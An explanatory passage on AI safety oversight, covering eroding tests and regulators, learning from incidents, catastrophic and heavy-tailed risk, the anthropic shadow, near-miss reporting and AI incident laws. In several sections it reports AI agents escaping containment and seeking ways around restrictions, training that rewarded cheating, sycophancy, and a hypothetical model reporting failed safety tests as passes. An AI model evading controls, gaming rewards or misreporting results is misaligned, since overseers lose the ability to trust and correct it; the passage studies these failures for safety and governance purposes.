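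The size of the effect depends largely on the simplifying assumption that all AI capacity wears out every period. If only a quarter wore out and new investment fell by 20%, capacity would be just 5% lower. The probabilities are also illustrative. When Pinter asked several language models for plausible values for a simpler version of the model, their central answers implied a yearly loss probability between 0.1% and 1.3%, though this is weak evidence about the real economy. The mechanism also works only if a disaster makes the whole economy poorer. The incidents of 2026 were far too small to do that, and investors who saw AI as the best defence against the next attack might respond by building more of it.

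### Tests that fall behind

Competition can also weaken the tests that are supposed to reveal danger before an accident does. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, placed dangerous abilities on a single scale and took the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a system is. If the true level is y and the tests have sensitivity r(u) at each level u, the probability that they find nothing above some lower level z is

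exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from z to y.

Suppose the danger scale runs from 0 to 10 and a company wants to know when its systems pass 5. With a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level, the company has an e^(−2.5) chance, about 8%, of still having missed the crossing when the true level reaches 10. If it stops paying for good tests above level 6 and the sensitivity there drops to 0.1, that chance rises to e^(−0.9), about 41%. The older tests still work as well as before, but they cover levels that the systems have already passed.

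In a longer simulation, Bova and colleagues started with generous spending on new tests, then cut it sharply as AI systems became more capable and the rewards for releasing them first grew. The early spending had produced tests for dangers the systems did not yet pose, so for a while the estimates became more accurate. Once the systems advanced beyond what those tests covered, the estimates fell increasingly far below the true danger, and the crossing was detected late or not at all.

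The decline in spending is an input to the simulation, so the simulation doesn't show that competition causes companies to spend less. Bova and colleagues based this decline on earlier models of technology races, in which developers give up safety to be first. Such a decline would be hard to notice because accuracy in the simulation improves just before it collapses. A company that judged its tests by their recent record would be most confident shortly before they failed.

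In this model, an incident would act as an unplanned test. If an agent breaks into another company, its developer learns that the danger is at least that high, and its estimate jumps. Unless the developer also runs tests at higher levels, the gap will start to open again with the next, more capable system. The model leaves out false alarms and treats danger as a single quantity, so it can't be used to calculate how far behind any real laboratory is.

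### Inspectors who find nothing

Paying outsiders to check AI companies could avoid some of this pressure, but only if those outsiders have a reason to keep checking. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a proposed system in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to show that they meet those targets. A regulator can invest in good detection methods or do the minimum. Companies see which it has chosen before deciding how carefully to behave, and some behave safely only when a capable regulator is watching.

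A government might pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Or it might pay every regulator and take the money back from any that missed an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. In their main example, good detection costs the regulator 1 unit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while minimal effort costs nothing and catches none. The government's payment is 1.2 units. Their formulas give the following net income for a regulator.

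| How companies behave | Bounty, good detection | Bounty, minimal effort | Vigilant incentive, good detection | Vigilant incentive, minimal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when watched | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

With the bounty in this example, good detection always loses money. A bounty above about 1.67 would make it profitable if companies stayed unsafe whatever the regulator did. But once companies became safe in response to good detection, the regulator would catch nobody and earn nothing, however large the bounty. It would stop investing, and the companies would become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues found that the system rarely leaves this state, which is closer to lasting erosion than to a cycle.

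The vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterrence, so a regulator can earn money in a year when it finds nothing. It works best with companies that are safe only when watched. If companies become reliably safe, regulators earn more from minimal effort (1.20 against 0.20), and some relax. Unsafe behaviour can then return. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this complacency, which amounts to a cycle of erosion and recovery that can occur without an accident.

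The model includes no public disaster that changes what governments pay, so it can't show whether an incident would restore a failed system of regulation. Incidents could still be useful, because a government can withdraw a payment only if it discovers that a regulator missed something, and an accident is one way to discover that. Relying on accidents for this would be a poor plan, so the proposal also requires governments to monitor AI companies themselves. A drawback of the payments is that they can slow companies down when the risk is actually low.

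The auditors in the White House accord and the evaluators promised by Anthropic and OpenAI could face a similar problem. A company that hires an evaluator may see a year of clean reports as a reason to spend less on evaluation. If a laboratory behaved well only under close inspection, an evaluator paid according to the faults it found would have little reason to invest in its methods, because closer inspection would leave it fewer faults to find.

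### When rivals can tighten together

Whether a company can keep a safeguard it adds after an accident depends partly on what its rivals do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two laboratories are considering the same new check. Running it lowers a laboratory's payoff by 2 units. A laboratory that adopts it alone also loses 5 units by falling behind, and its rival gains 1 unit from the lead. Both laboratories value the check's protection equally.

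| Value of the check to each laboratory | What happens |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Neither wants it |
| 2 to 3 | Both would gain if both adopted it, but each would do better by dropping its own |
| 3 to 7 | Each keeps it as long as the other does |
| More than 7 | Each keeps it whatever the other does |

An incident can raise the value that laboratories place on the check. If both learn that their systems have the same weakness, the value might rise from 1 to 5 for each of them. They can then tighten together if each can see what the other is doing. If only one laboratory changes its mind, its rival never adopts the check, and a value of 5 is too low to justify the disadvantage of being the only one to keep it. As memories fade, a shared value of 5 may also slip below 3, and then only an enforceable rule would keep the check in place.

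The gap between 3 and 7 exists because, in this example, falling behind hurts a laboratory more than getting ahead helps it. If getting ahead were also worth 5 units, seeing the rival's checks would not be enough, and any check worth between 2 and 7 would need enforcement. Laboratories that expect the winner to take most of the market may be in this position.

After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, rival operators tightened oversight together. Very little radiation escaped, but the accident damaged public confidence in all nuclear power, so one careless operator could now hurt the others. Before the end of the year, the American industry had set up and paid for a body that inspected its members' plants and compared their performance. Operators around the world copied the idea after Chernobyl. After the Cruise accident, by contrast, Waymo was free to keep expanding. This may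 have been the right outcome, since Waymo could reasonably say that its cars had a different record, but it gave other companies little reason to add checks.

The AI incidents of 2026 fall somewhere in between. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar break-ins and built similar monitoring tools, so the weakness evidently wasn't limited to one company. Other developers could still blame poor management at those two companies, and a rival that had disclosed no incident had less reason to pay for the same repairs. On 9 September, OpenAI called for binding national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company that already pays for extra checks would benefit if its competitors had to pay for them too, though it might also want rules that suit its own methods.

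Pinter's model gives qualified support to the case for moving together. In one version, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for work it hasn't done. If all firms verify more without changing their AI capacity, useful production expands and wages rise. But useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the fall in diversion, and people aren't necessarily better off. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification does make them better off. Output stays about the same at first, because agents use the smaller capacity more productively, and the risk of a common loss falls. A firm has too little reason to make this shift alone, since it would pay the whole cost while the lower risk benefited everyone.

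This kind of coordination requires each company to know that the others have made the shift. Outside evaluators could help if they worked at every leading laboratory and reported whether particular checks were still running. The promises from Anthropic and OpenAI would cover two of those laboratories, and a company outside the arrangement could still gain from their restraint.

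## Catastrophic failures and the limits of learning from incidents

Even if rival laboratories restored their checks together after every incident, they could keep doing so only if they recovered from each one. The cycle of erosion and repair ends at the first unrecoverable failure, because nobody can then make the repair.

### The argument against trial and error

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known statement of this problem. It concerns disasters that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People have learned to cope with poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics because these have happened many times and left survivors who could do better. An existential disaster would leave no such opportunity, so Bostrom concluded that the usual approach, to "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", cannot work for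 such risks. People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. He doubted this would be easy, since people may not be afraid enough of something they have never seen.

His earliest man-made example is the first test of an atomic bomb. Some people worried at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but those who had to decide in 1945 could not find out by trial and error.

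An error can end trial and error for the people it harms while others still learn from it. Losing a database and all its backups might put a small software company out of business, but its competitors could read about the loss and protect their own data. Fatal air crashes are unrecoverable for the people on board, but aviation became safer partly because others investigated them. Bostrom distinguishes such local losses from global ones, and his argument applies fully only when a failure leaves no outsiders who can learn from it.

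The usual reply is that smaller failures come first. The history of nuclear power partly supports this, since several safety improvements followed accidents less severe than the worst a reactor could have. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) recounts how an accident at an experimental reactor in Idaho led to a rule that a reactor's design must damp the reaction as its power rises. The 1957 fire at Windscale in England encouraged engineers to put several barriers between the fuel and the outside world. After Three Mile Island, plants got full control-room simulators and new emergency instructions.

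But Fukushima is on the same list, and it came after all of those repairs. The reply therefore works only if smaller failures happen first, they share causes with the catastrophe, and people repair those causes in time. A gradual catastrophe might not produce any visible failure. Bostrom includes outcomes in which a civilization slowly and irreversibly loses what it values, and this could happen without anything that looks like an accident on any single day.

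### How the chances add up

The formula for a clean record, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance of getting through n serious accidents, if p is now the chance that each one is unrecoverable. With p at 5%, the chance of surviving ten accidents is about 60%. At 10% it is about 35%. When the chance differs from one accident to the next, the formula becomes a product with one term for each accident. If it starts at 2% and doubles every time, the chance of surviving five is

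0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 × 0.68 ≈ 49%.

| Chance that an accident is unrecoverable | Survive five accidents | Survive ten accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2% every time | 90% | 82% |
| 5% every time | 77% | 60% |
| 10% every time | 59% | 35% |
| 2% at first, doubling each time | 49% | 0% |
| 5% at first, halving each time | 91% | 90% |

Survival reaches zero in the doubling case because the seventh accident would be certain to be unrecoverable. Successful learning would have to achieve something like the halving case, where survival stays near 90% however many accidents follow. If the chance that each accident is unrecoverable stays fixed, however small it is, survival eventually falls close to zero.

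The chance that an accident is unrecoverable might rise because AI systems become more capable, so that the same mistake does more harm. It can also rise because repairs prevent mainly recoverable accidents, which is less alarming. Suppose one accident in 20 is unrecoverable, and a company's repairs then prevent nine-tenths of the other 19. About two recoverable accidents remain for every unrecoverable one, so the chance per accident rises from 5% to 34%, even though unrecoverable failures are no more frequent than before. The number of unrecoverable failures per year is a better measure of the danger, because it depends on the frequency of accidents as well as their severity.

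The speed of erosion affects how often accidents happen. In the invented reset model, halving it lengthened the median gap between accidents from 9.3 to 14.8 years, which would mean about seven accidents in a century instead of 11. If 5% of accidents were unrecoverable, the slower erosion would raise the chance of surviving the century from about 57% to 70%, even if nobody learned anything from them.

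Nobody knows the true value of p, the chance that an accident is unrecoverable. Suppose someone thinks p is equally likely to be zero or 10%. The average is 5%, but the chance of surviving ten accidents is 67%, higher than the 60% it would be if p were known to be 5%, because there is a 50% chance that p is zero and survival is certain. After ten survivals, this person should put the probability that p is 10% at about 26%, and the chance that the next accident is unrecoverable at 2.6%.

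In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) warns about simple models of this type, commenting on one that treats the risk of an AI catastrophe as a series of protective layers. He argues that someone with no reason to prefer one estimate over another should find disaster more likely than it first appears, because of how the layers are related. He also distinguishes risk from uncertainty, where there may be no sound basis for a probability. The percentages above illustrate how chances compound, but they are not estimates of the danger from AI.

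### When repairs carry over, and when they don't

The chance of catastrophe per accident is more likely to fall if repairs after small failures also protect against large ones. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July and September 2026 needed a route to the internet, and a far more dangerous agent would need one too. Closing the routes that the earlier agents found should therefore help against both kinds of agent, unless the more capable one can find a route that nobody has noticed.

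*Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses Apollo 1 as an example of learning from a disaster. In 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the mission's three astronauts. Engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable materials. NASA later attempted seven moon landings and succeeded in six. Yudkowsky and Soares think the agency could learn from the fire because it understood every component and was already close to having a spacecraft that worked.

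They say AI companies are in a different position. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and go along with their beliefs. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after publicity about users who had become psychotic or killed themselves.

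A repair like this could leave a shared cause in place. For example, training might teach a model to say whatever earns approval. If its developer removed the obvious flattery, users would stop complaining, but the model might still report a failed safety test as a pass when its supervisors hoped for one. If people later relied on such reports to run something dangerous, the catastrophe would have the same cause as the flattery, but the earlier repair would have hidden that warning sign.

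Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI, claim that nobody can analyse such failures in detail. That claim now looks too strong, because OpenAI concluded that its training had rewarded some of the cheating before the Hugging Face break-in. This is a causal finding, but it does not show what the model learned from those rewards.

Small failures may also have nothing in common with the catastrophe. A terrorist might manipulate a model into ignoring its safety training and use it to make a biological weapon. The developer could respond by making the model harder to manipulate and checking customers more carefully, but neither change would do much about a model that pursued its own aims. *If Anyone Builds It* considers this mismatch likely because an AI clever enough to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. A system a tenth as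 capable would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so the disasters people survive would come from weaker systems with different faults.

That argument depends on a fairly sharp threshold between systems that cannot do serious harm and systems that nobody can stop. The incidents of 2026 fall somewhere in between. OpenAI's agents were weak enough for staff to stop them, but they kept looking for ways around their restrictions, which is at least part of what people fear from a stronger system. Outsiders can't tell whether the agents resemble such a system in more than their behaviour.

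A single accident can also have some causes that recur in later accidents and others that don't. Challenger's leaking seal and the foam that hit Columbia were unrelated engineering faults, and no improvement to the seal could have saved Columbia. But some of the same management habits contributed to both accidents.

### Evidence that would distinguish the cases

After repairing a failure, developers can get some evidence of whether the underlying tendency is gone by recreating the failure with changes to details that the repair did not address. A model that no longer flatters users about their business plans might still mislead its supervisors about test results, in which case the repair removed only a symptom. A model that passes the new tests may have lost the tendency, though it could also have learned to recognize tests.

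Near misses that share the catastrophe's features are more informative. For an AI escape, such near misses might include attempts to disable monitoring or copy the model to an outside computer. The table lists what we would expect to see in each case after a repair.

| Evidence after a repair | Repairs carry over | Repairs remove only symptoms | Causes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same failure in new forms | Becomes rare | Continues | Becomes rare |
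| Near misses resembling the catastrophe | Become rare | Continue | Continue |
| Removing the suspected cause | Reduces both kinds of failure | Would reduce both, but nobody has done it | Reduces only the small failures |

Comparing companies could also help test whether small and large failures share causes. If they do, companies with many small failures should also have a greater number of severe near misses. The comparison would need to account for how hard each company looks, because a company that looks harder finds more of both. It might also fail once repairs have hidden the small failures at the companies with the worst underlying problems.

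This would not settle the matter completely, because someone has to decide what counts as a near miss for an unprecedented catastrophe, and people who disagree about the catastrophe will probably disagree about that too. But a developer that announced a repair and could not show any effect on the more serious near misses would have little reason to claim that it had made a catastrophe less likely.

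### When a few events cause most of the harm

Small failures can also mislead people about how bad a large one would be. The severity of nuclear accidents seems to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are common enough to account for much of the total harm.

Wheatley and colleagues collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014, counting any that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They measured each accident by its cost in 2013 dollars, covering property, clean-up, evacuation, lost production and fines, plus $6 million for every death. For most of the analysis, they used only accidents that cost at least $20 million.

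The costs after 1980 fitted a Pareto distribution. For a cost of x million dollars,

P(cost ≥ x) = (20/x)^0.55.

Under this formula, an accident ten times as expensive is only about 3.5 times as rare. Accidents costing $2 billion to $20 billion therefore do nearly three times as much total damage as those costing $200 million to $2 billion, and the total nearly triples again in the next band. The researchers estimated that the industry had about one accident a year costing more than $20 million, so 30 such accidents would take about 30 years.

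| Cost of at least | Share of events | Chance that 30 events include none this large |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 28% | Under 0.01% |
| $2 billion | 8% | 8% |
| $20 billion | 2.2% | 51% |
| $200 billion | 0.6% | 83% |

A regulator could study nuclear accidents for 30 years, know the ordinary ones thoroughly, and still have an even chance of never having seen one that cost $20 billion. In the 2015 data, Fukushima accounted for close to 60% of the cost of all 174 events. The later published version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* reports that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events.

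Even the average loss is hard to estimate from such a record. With an exponent below 1, the formula has a finite average only if there is a limit to how bad an accident can be. If Fukushima is the limit, the expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year. If an accident could be ten times worse, it is about $5.5 billion. The record can't be used to choose between these figures, because no accident of that larger size has happened.

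Nuclear accidents became less frequent from the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. Their median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones, and that better control of a complex system often has this effect. If they are right, nuclear operators learned a great deal from smaller failures but remained exposed to the most serious ones.

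The evidence that moderate accidents became cheaper is stronger than the evidence that the tail grew. Only 44 events before 1980 cost more than $20 million. If the later formula had applied all along, there would still have been about a 45% chance that none of them cost as much as Chernobyl, which cost roughly $30 billion on the 2015 figures. Even the fall in the median may not mean that reactors became safer. The researchers acknowledge that operators may have started reporting more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would also lower the median.

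Sornette uses the term "dragon-kings" for events so extreme that they seem to belong to a different distribution from the rest. On a logarithmic scale of radiation released, most nuclear accidents score below 5. Four score between 7 and 8: Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. One explanation for the gap is that an accident runs out of control once it passes a certain point. If so, engineers who had studied only accidents below that point might know very little about the ones beyond it.

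This analysis used only 15 events, and a model with a separate group of extreme accidents fitted the data better (p = 0.04). Three Mile Island is a surprising member of that group, since by standard accounts very little radiation escaped there. The corresponding test on costs gave p-values around 0.1, which most statisticians would not accept as significant. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), from the same research group, notes that the shape of the nuclear data weakens such tests, but still concludes that the largest accidents are dragon-kings.

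Some nuclear experts object to the whole approach, arguing that every reactor is different and each accident leads to changes, so the past is a poor sample of the future. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same difficulty and still find stable patterns in losses. But their own forecasts have changed a good deal. In 2015 they gave a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. A summary of their later work, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), put the period at 60 to 150 years.

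Engineers can avoid relying on past accidents by working out how a plant might fail and how likely each step is. But *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), also from Sornette's group, found that such analyses predicted hardly any losses above $1 billion, whereas the actual record had no obvious upper limit. Defenders reply that many of the analyses were not meant to cover everything and often left out events that begin outside the plant. That is a fair defence of the method, but anyone who took the results as the total risk would have been badly misled.

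### The anthropic shadow

The historical record can't include disasters that would have left nobody to keep it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this gap makes people underestimate the risk of extinction. "Anthropic" here refers to human observers, not the AI company.

In their simplest model, a catastrophe occurs in some past period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Among people who exist afterwards, the probability that there was a catastrophe in their past is

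PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

In the paper's example, a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P), and observers have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q). Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the catastrophe would strike 500, and observers would survive on 50 of those. Observers would then exist on 550 planets, but only one in 11 of these planets would have a catastrophe in its past. The true probability is 5.5 times that fraction. As Q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, and the paper concludes that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

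Ćirković and colleagues applied this argument mainly to natural hazards that people estimate from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people. The bias is smaller when there is evidence from elsewhere, such as telescope counts of asteroids. Ćirković and colleagues noted that deep history provides little information about man-made dangers, among which they included AI. Applying their argument to AI therefore extends it to a much shorter record.

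The argument has critics. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, concluded that naively relying on past frequencies was probably fine, though its author admitted a high chance of having missed something. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) explained more fully where the argument goes wrong.

He agrees that survivors should expect to find fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, because long survival is unlikely if catastrophes are common. In his analysis, the two effects cancel out.

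For example, using the paper's numbers, suppose that people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, knowing that each eruption had a 10% chance of leaving survivors. They are deciding whether the true rate per period is one in two or one in 11.

| Probability of the evidence | If the true rate is 1 in 2 | If the true rate is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
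| Finding exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The second row alone favours the higher rate by about four to one, which is the anthropic shadow. The first row favours the lower rate by about 280 to one. Together, the two rows favour the lower rate, which matches the observed frequency, by about 72 to one.

The general result follows from a short formula. With k eruptions in n periods, the probability of that history with no fatal eruption is

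(n choose k) × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ.

The last factor accounts for survival and does not contain P. Once people have counted the eruptions, knowing that none was fatal adds no information about how often they happen. Thomas compares this to flipping a coin near a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. A person who has already counted the heads learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

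A defender of the shadow could say that the dog's owner would have been there to hear a bark, whereas nobody would have been there to notice an extinction. To test this objection, Thomas imagines an observer on Mars whose existence doesn't depend on what happens on Earth. She has the same geological records as a person living on Earth at the same time, and she can clearly treat the long survival of life on Earth as evidence. Thomas sees no reason why the person on Earth should draw a different conclusion.

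This last step is the most disputable. Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and some approaches change the probability of a hypothesis according to how many observers it implies. Thomas defends his own view and expects others to contest it. His criticism of earlier papers is easier to defend. He says that they did not discuss the choice of approach openly, and that their corrections left out evidence that should count.

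If he is right, survivors don't need to multiply their estimates by 5.5, but they still have the ordinary problem of a short record. By the rule of three, a thousand generations without a fatal eruption would support an upper bound of about 0.3% per generation, while ten would support hardly anything. On Thomas's view, the person who survived ten accidents could justifiably lower her estimate from 5% to 2.6%, but only because she assumed that p was the same for all of them.

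His argument doesn't remove ordinary survivorship bias, which is a separate problem. A researcher who asked today's AI companies about their worst incidents would miss any company that an incident had driven out of business. This bias comes from choosing companies after the outcome, so she could avoid it by following every company from its founding. Correcting for changes in the systems themselves would be much harder, because ten accidents with agents that can delete a database provide little evidence about the first accident with an agent that runs a power grid.

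## Feedback that does not wait for an accident

People learn little from small accidents about kinds of accident that have never happened. To anticipate one, an organization has to tie its oversight to something it can observe in quiet periods, such as near misses or the results of test attacks on its own defences. It can also commit to oversight in advance, while it still takes the danger seriously. These measures can erode too, because people still have to collect the information and act on it.

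### Near misses and how people read them

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines.

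The United States responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, add many of the reports to a public database, and alert whoever can fix the problem. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

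Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure danger. A rise may mean that flying has become riskier or that more people trust the reporting system. The system would erode if the regulator began using reports against the people who sent them, or if those people saw that their reports changed nothing.

Even a complete record of near misses helps only if people treat them as warnings. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful space mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

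In a second set of experiments, students ran a simulated Mars rover for rewards that depended on their decisions. Dillon and Tinsley gave all the students data on failures, but gave only some an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it tended to make riskier choices. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. Giving people better statistics may therefore not be enough to make them more careful.

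Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes similar results for hurricanes. People who had experienced a near miss were less willing to evacuate and chose less insurance than people who had not, and some chose no insurance. The participants included experts in risk analysis and natural disasters, who made the same mistake as the general public.

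These results seem to conflict with Gallagher's finding that households bought more flood insurance after seeing a nearby flood on television. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) offers a possible explanation. People take more precautions when they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, but more risks when they see it as a disaster that was avoided. Pictures of a flooded town probably encourage the more cautious view. Organizations can also take that view of near misses, as NASA partly did after the shuttle's two close calls in 1999.

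The reassuring interpretation is usually wrong. Suppose a company thinks its coding agent tries to delete live data once in 1,000 runs and that a filter misses one attempt in ten, so it expects to lose data once in 10,000 runs. Over the next 300 runs, the filter blocks three attempts. That suggests a rate of about one attempt in 100 runs, ten times what the company had assumed. The three blocked attempts are only weak evidence that the filter is reliable, because a filter that missed 60% of attempts would still have a 6% chance of stopping three in a row. The company should now expect to lose data about once in 1,000 runs, although a manager who saw only that the filter had worked every time might feel reassured.

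### Turning a near miss into a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a method for making this correction. Since 1979 its accident sequence precursor programme has calculated how close individual events at nuclear plants came to damaging the reactor core. It relies mainly on reports that operators must file by law.

Analysts start with a model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures that could damage the core and gives each failure a probability. They then set the probability to one for anything that failed during the event. Equipment that worked keeps its usual probability of failure, since it might have failed on another day. The event's score is the chance of core damage in this altered model.

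Sometimes a piece of equipment is broken for a while but nothing happens that would require it. In that case

score = (yearly risk with the fault − usual yearly risk) × years the fault lasted.

For example, if a broken pump raises the yearly risk of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, and it stays broken for three months, the score is 1 in 100,000.

The commission counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The lining held, so the event would not appear in a record of accidents. The commission's analysts scored it at about 6 in 1,000.

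A software company could use the same method. Suppose a permission block stops its agent from deleting the live database. If the block fails one time in 10 and the backups fail one time in 20, the chance of permanent loss was 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If the company then discovers that the backups were broken that week, the chance rises to 10%. Three events of the first kind and one of the second in a year add up to 11.5%, so the company could estimate, without having lost any data, that it would suffer a permanent loss about once every nine years.

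The estimate depends on accurate failure probabilities, and multiplying them assumes that the defences fail independently. If the same careless administrator set up both the block and the backups, they are more likely to fail together. The method also fits pumps better than AI agents, because an agent, unlike a pump, can look for another route when one is blocked. An agent that tried 20 different routes, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, would have about an 88% chance of getting through.

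Precursor analysis can erode without anyone closing the programme. Operators could report fewer events, or analysts could adopt more optimistic failure rates. The scores would then fall, and managers might treat the fall as a reason to inspect less.

### Commitments fixed in advance

A regulator or company can also decide, while it still takes a danger seriously, how it will act once its concern fades. Bhardwaj and Akkermans recommend encouraging and protecting whistleblowers, limiting the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they oversee, and tightening safety standards. The documentation for *When operators and regulators fall into a confidence trap* reports the effects of changing related settings in their model.

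| Lever | Change in the model | Result over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier whistleblowing | Insiders speak out when the safety gap passes 0.56 instead of 0.72 | No disaster, with six rounds of whistleblowing |
| Slightly less cooperation | Normal level falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | Disaster still happens |
| Much less cooperation | Normal level falls to 0.3 or below | No disaster |
| Firmer standards | Lessons from common failures improve standards 1.5 or 1.75 times as much | Disaster still happens |
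| Much firmer standards | The same lessons improve standards twice as much | No disaster, but little margin left |
| All three together | Whistleblowing at 0.65, cooperation at 0.2, standards at 1.5 | No disaster, with one round of whistleblowing near the end |

Whistleblowing comes closest to tying oversight to risk, because the insider in the model responds to the gap between ideal and actual safety. But each disclosure leads to only a modest review, so the insider has to keep speaking out. The regulator's trust stays high throughout, and the industry's capacity to prevent a disaster keeps shrinking. The model assumes that the insider sees the gap accurately and that the sixth warning is as effective as the first. In a real industry, six warnings in ten years with no disaster might look like false alarms.

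Reducing cooperation limits how far trust can lower the target for prevention capacity. In the base case, complete trust would lower the target to 0.375. With the normal level of cooperation at 0.3, the target could not fall below 0.625. The simulation doesn't include people changing jobs, so limiting moves between regulator and operator is only one guess about how to reduce cooperation. Such a limit might also deprive the regulator of people who understand the industry. Bhardwaj and Akkermans think there is a right amount of cooperation, but their runs show only benefits from reducing it, so they don't indicate at what point further reductions would do harm.

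Cooperation of 0.2 was enough by itself to prevent a disaster, so the combined run doesn't show that all three levers are necessary. The combination may have left a wider margin and needed less whistleblowing.

INSEAD Knowledge describes two further proposals from a related model. Executives would have to repay part of their earnings after a disaster, and regulators would appoint independent auditors, paid by the audited companies. Executives would repay money only after a disaster, but knowing about the rule gives them a reason to be careful beforehand. The rule would have little effect on executives who expected the disaster to come after people had stopped looking for someone to blame, and a board could agree to softer terms when it hired the next chief executive.

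### Reporting and audit rules for AI

Incident reporting for AI is becoming a legal duty, but most of the rules cover harm that has already happened. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the type of incident. The code also covers serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

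Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most reportable incidents involve injury or a catastrophe. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such a near miss counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and the developer has to notice it and judge it serious enough to report. The law also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, which is the kind of whistleblowing that Bhardwaj and Akkermans recommend.

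Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. Audits could find weak checks even in a year without a reportable incident, though they may become routine if auditors depend on the companies they audit for their next contract.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues for collecting AI near misses as well as accidents. It recommends simple reporting channels, protection for people who raise concerns, and routines for turning reports into new tests, product changes and instructions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether their reporting systems explicitly cover near misses, and separately on whether officials have published records of how they handled specific incidents. Both criteria are useful, because a government could require every near miss to be reported and then do nothing with the reports.

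*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists how much reporting to make compulsory among the field's open questions. A narrow duty misses early warnings, but a broad one may produce more reports than anybody can read. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulated a supervisor with more reports than it could process. Each month it received an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organized public testing and five from experts, and it had enough staff for half the work. An expert report took about five times as much work as a user's on average, so the five expert reports made up roughly a third of the total work.

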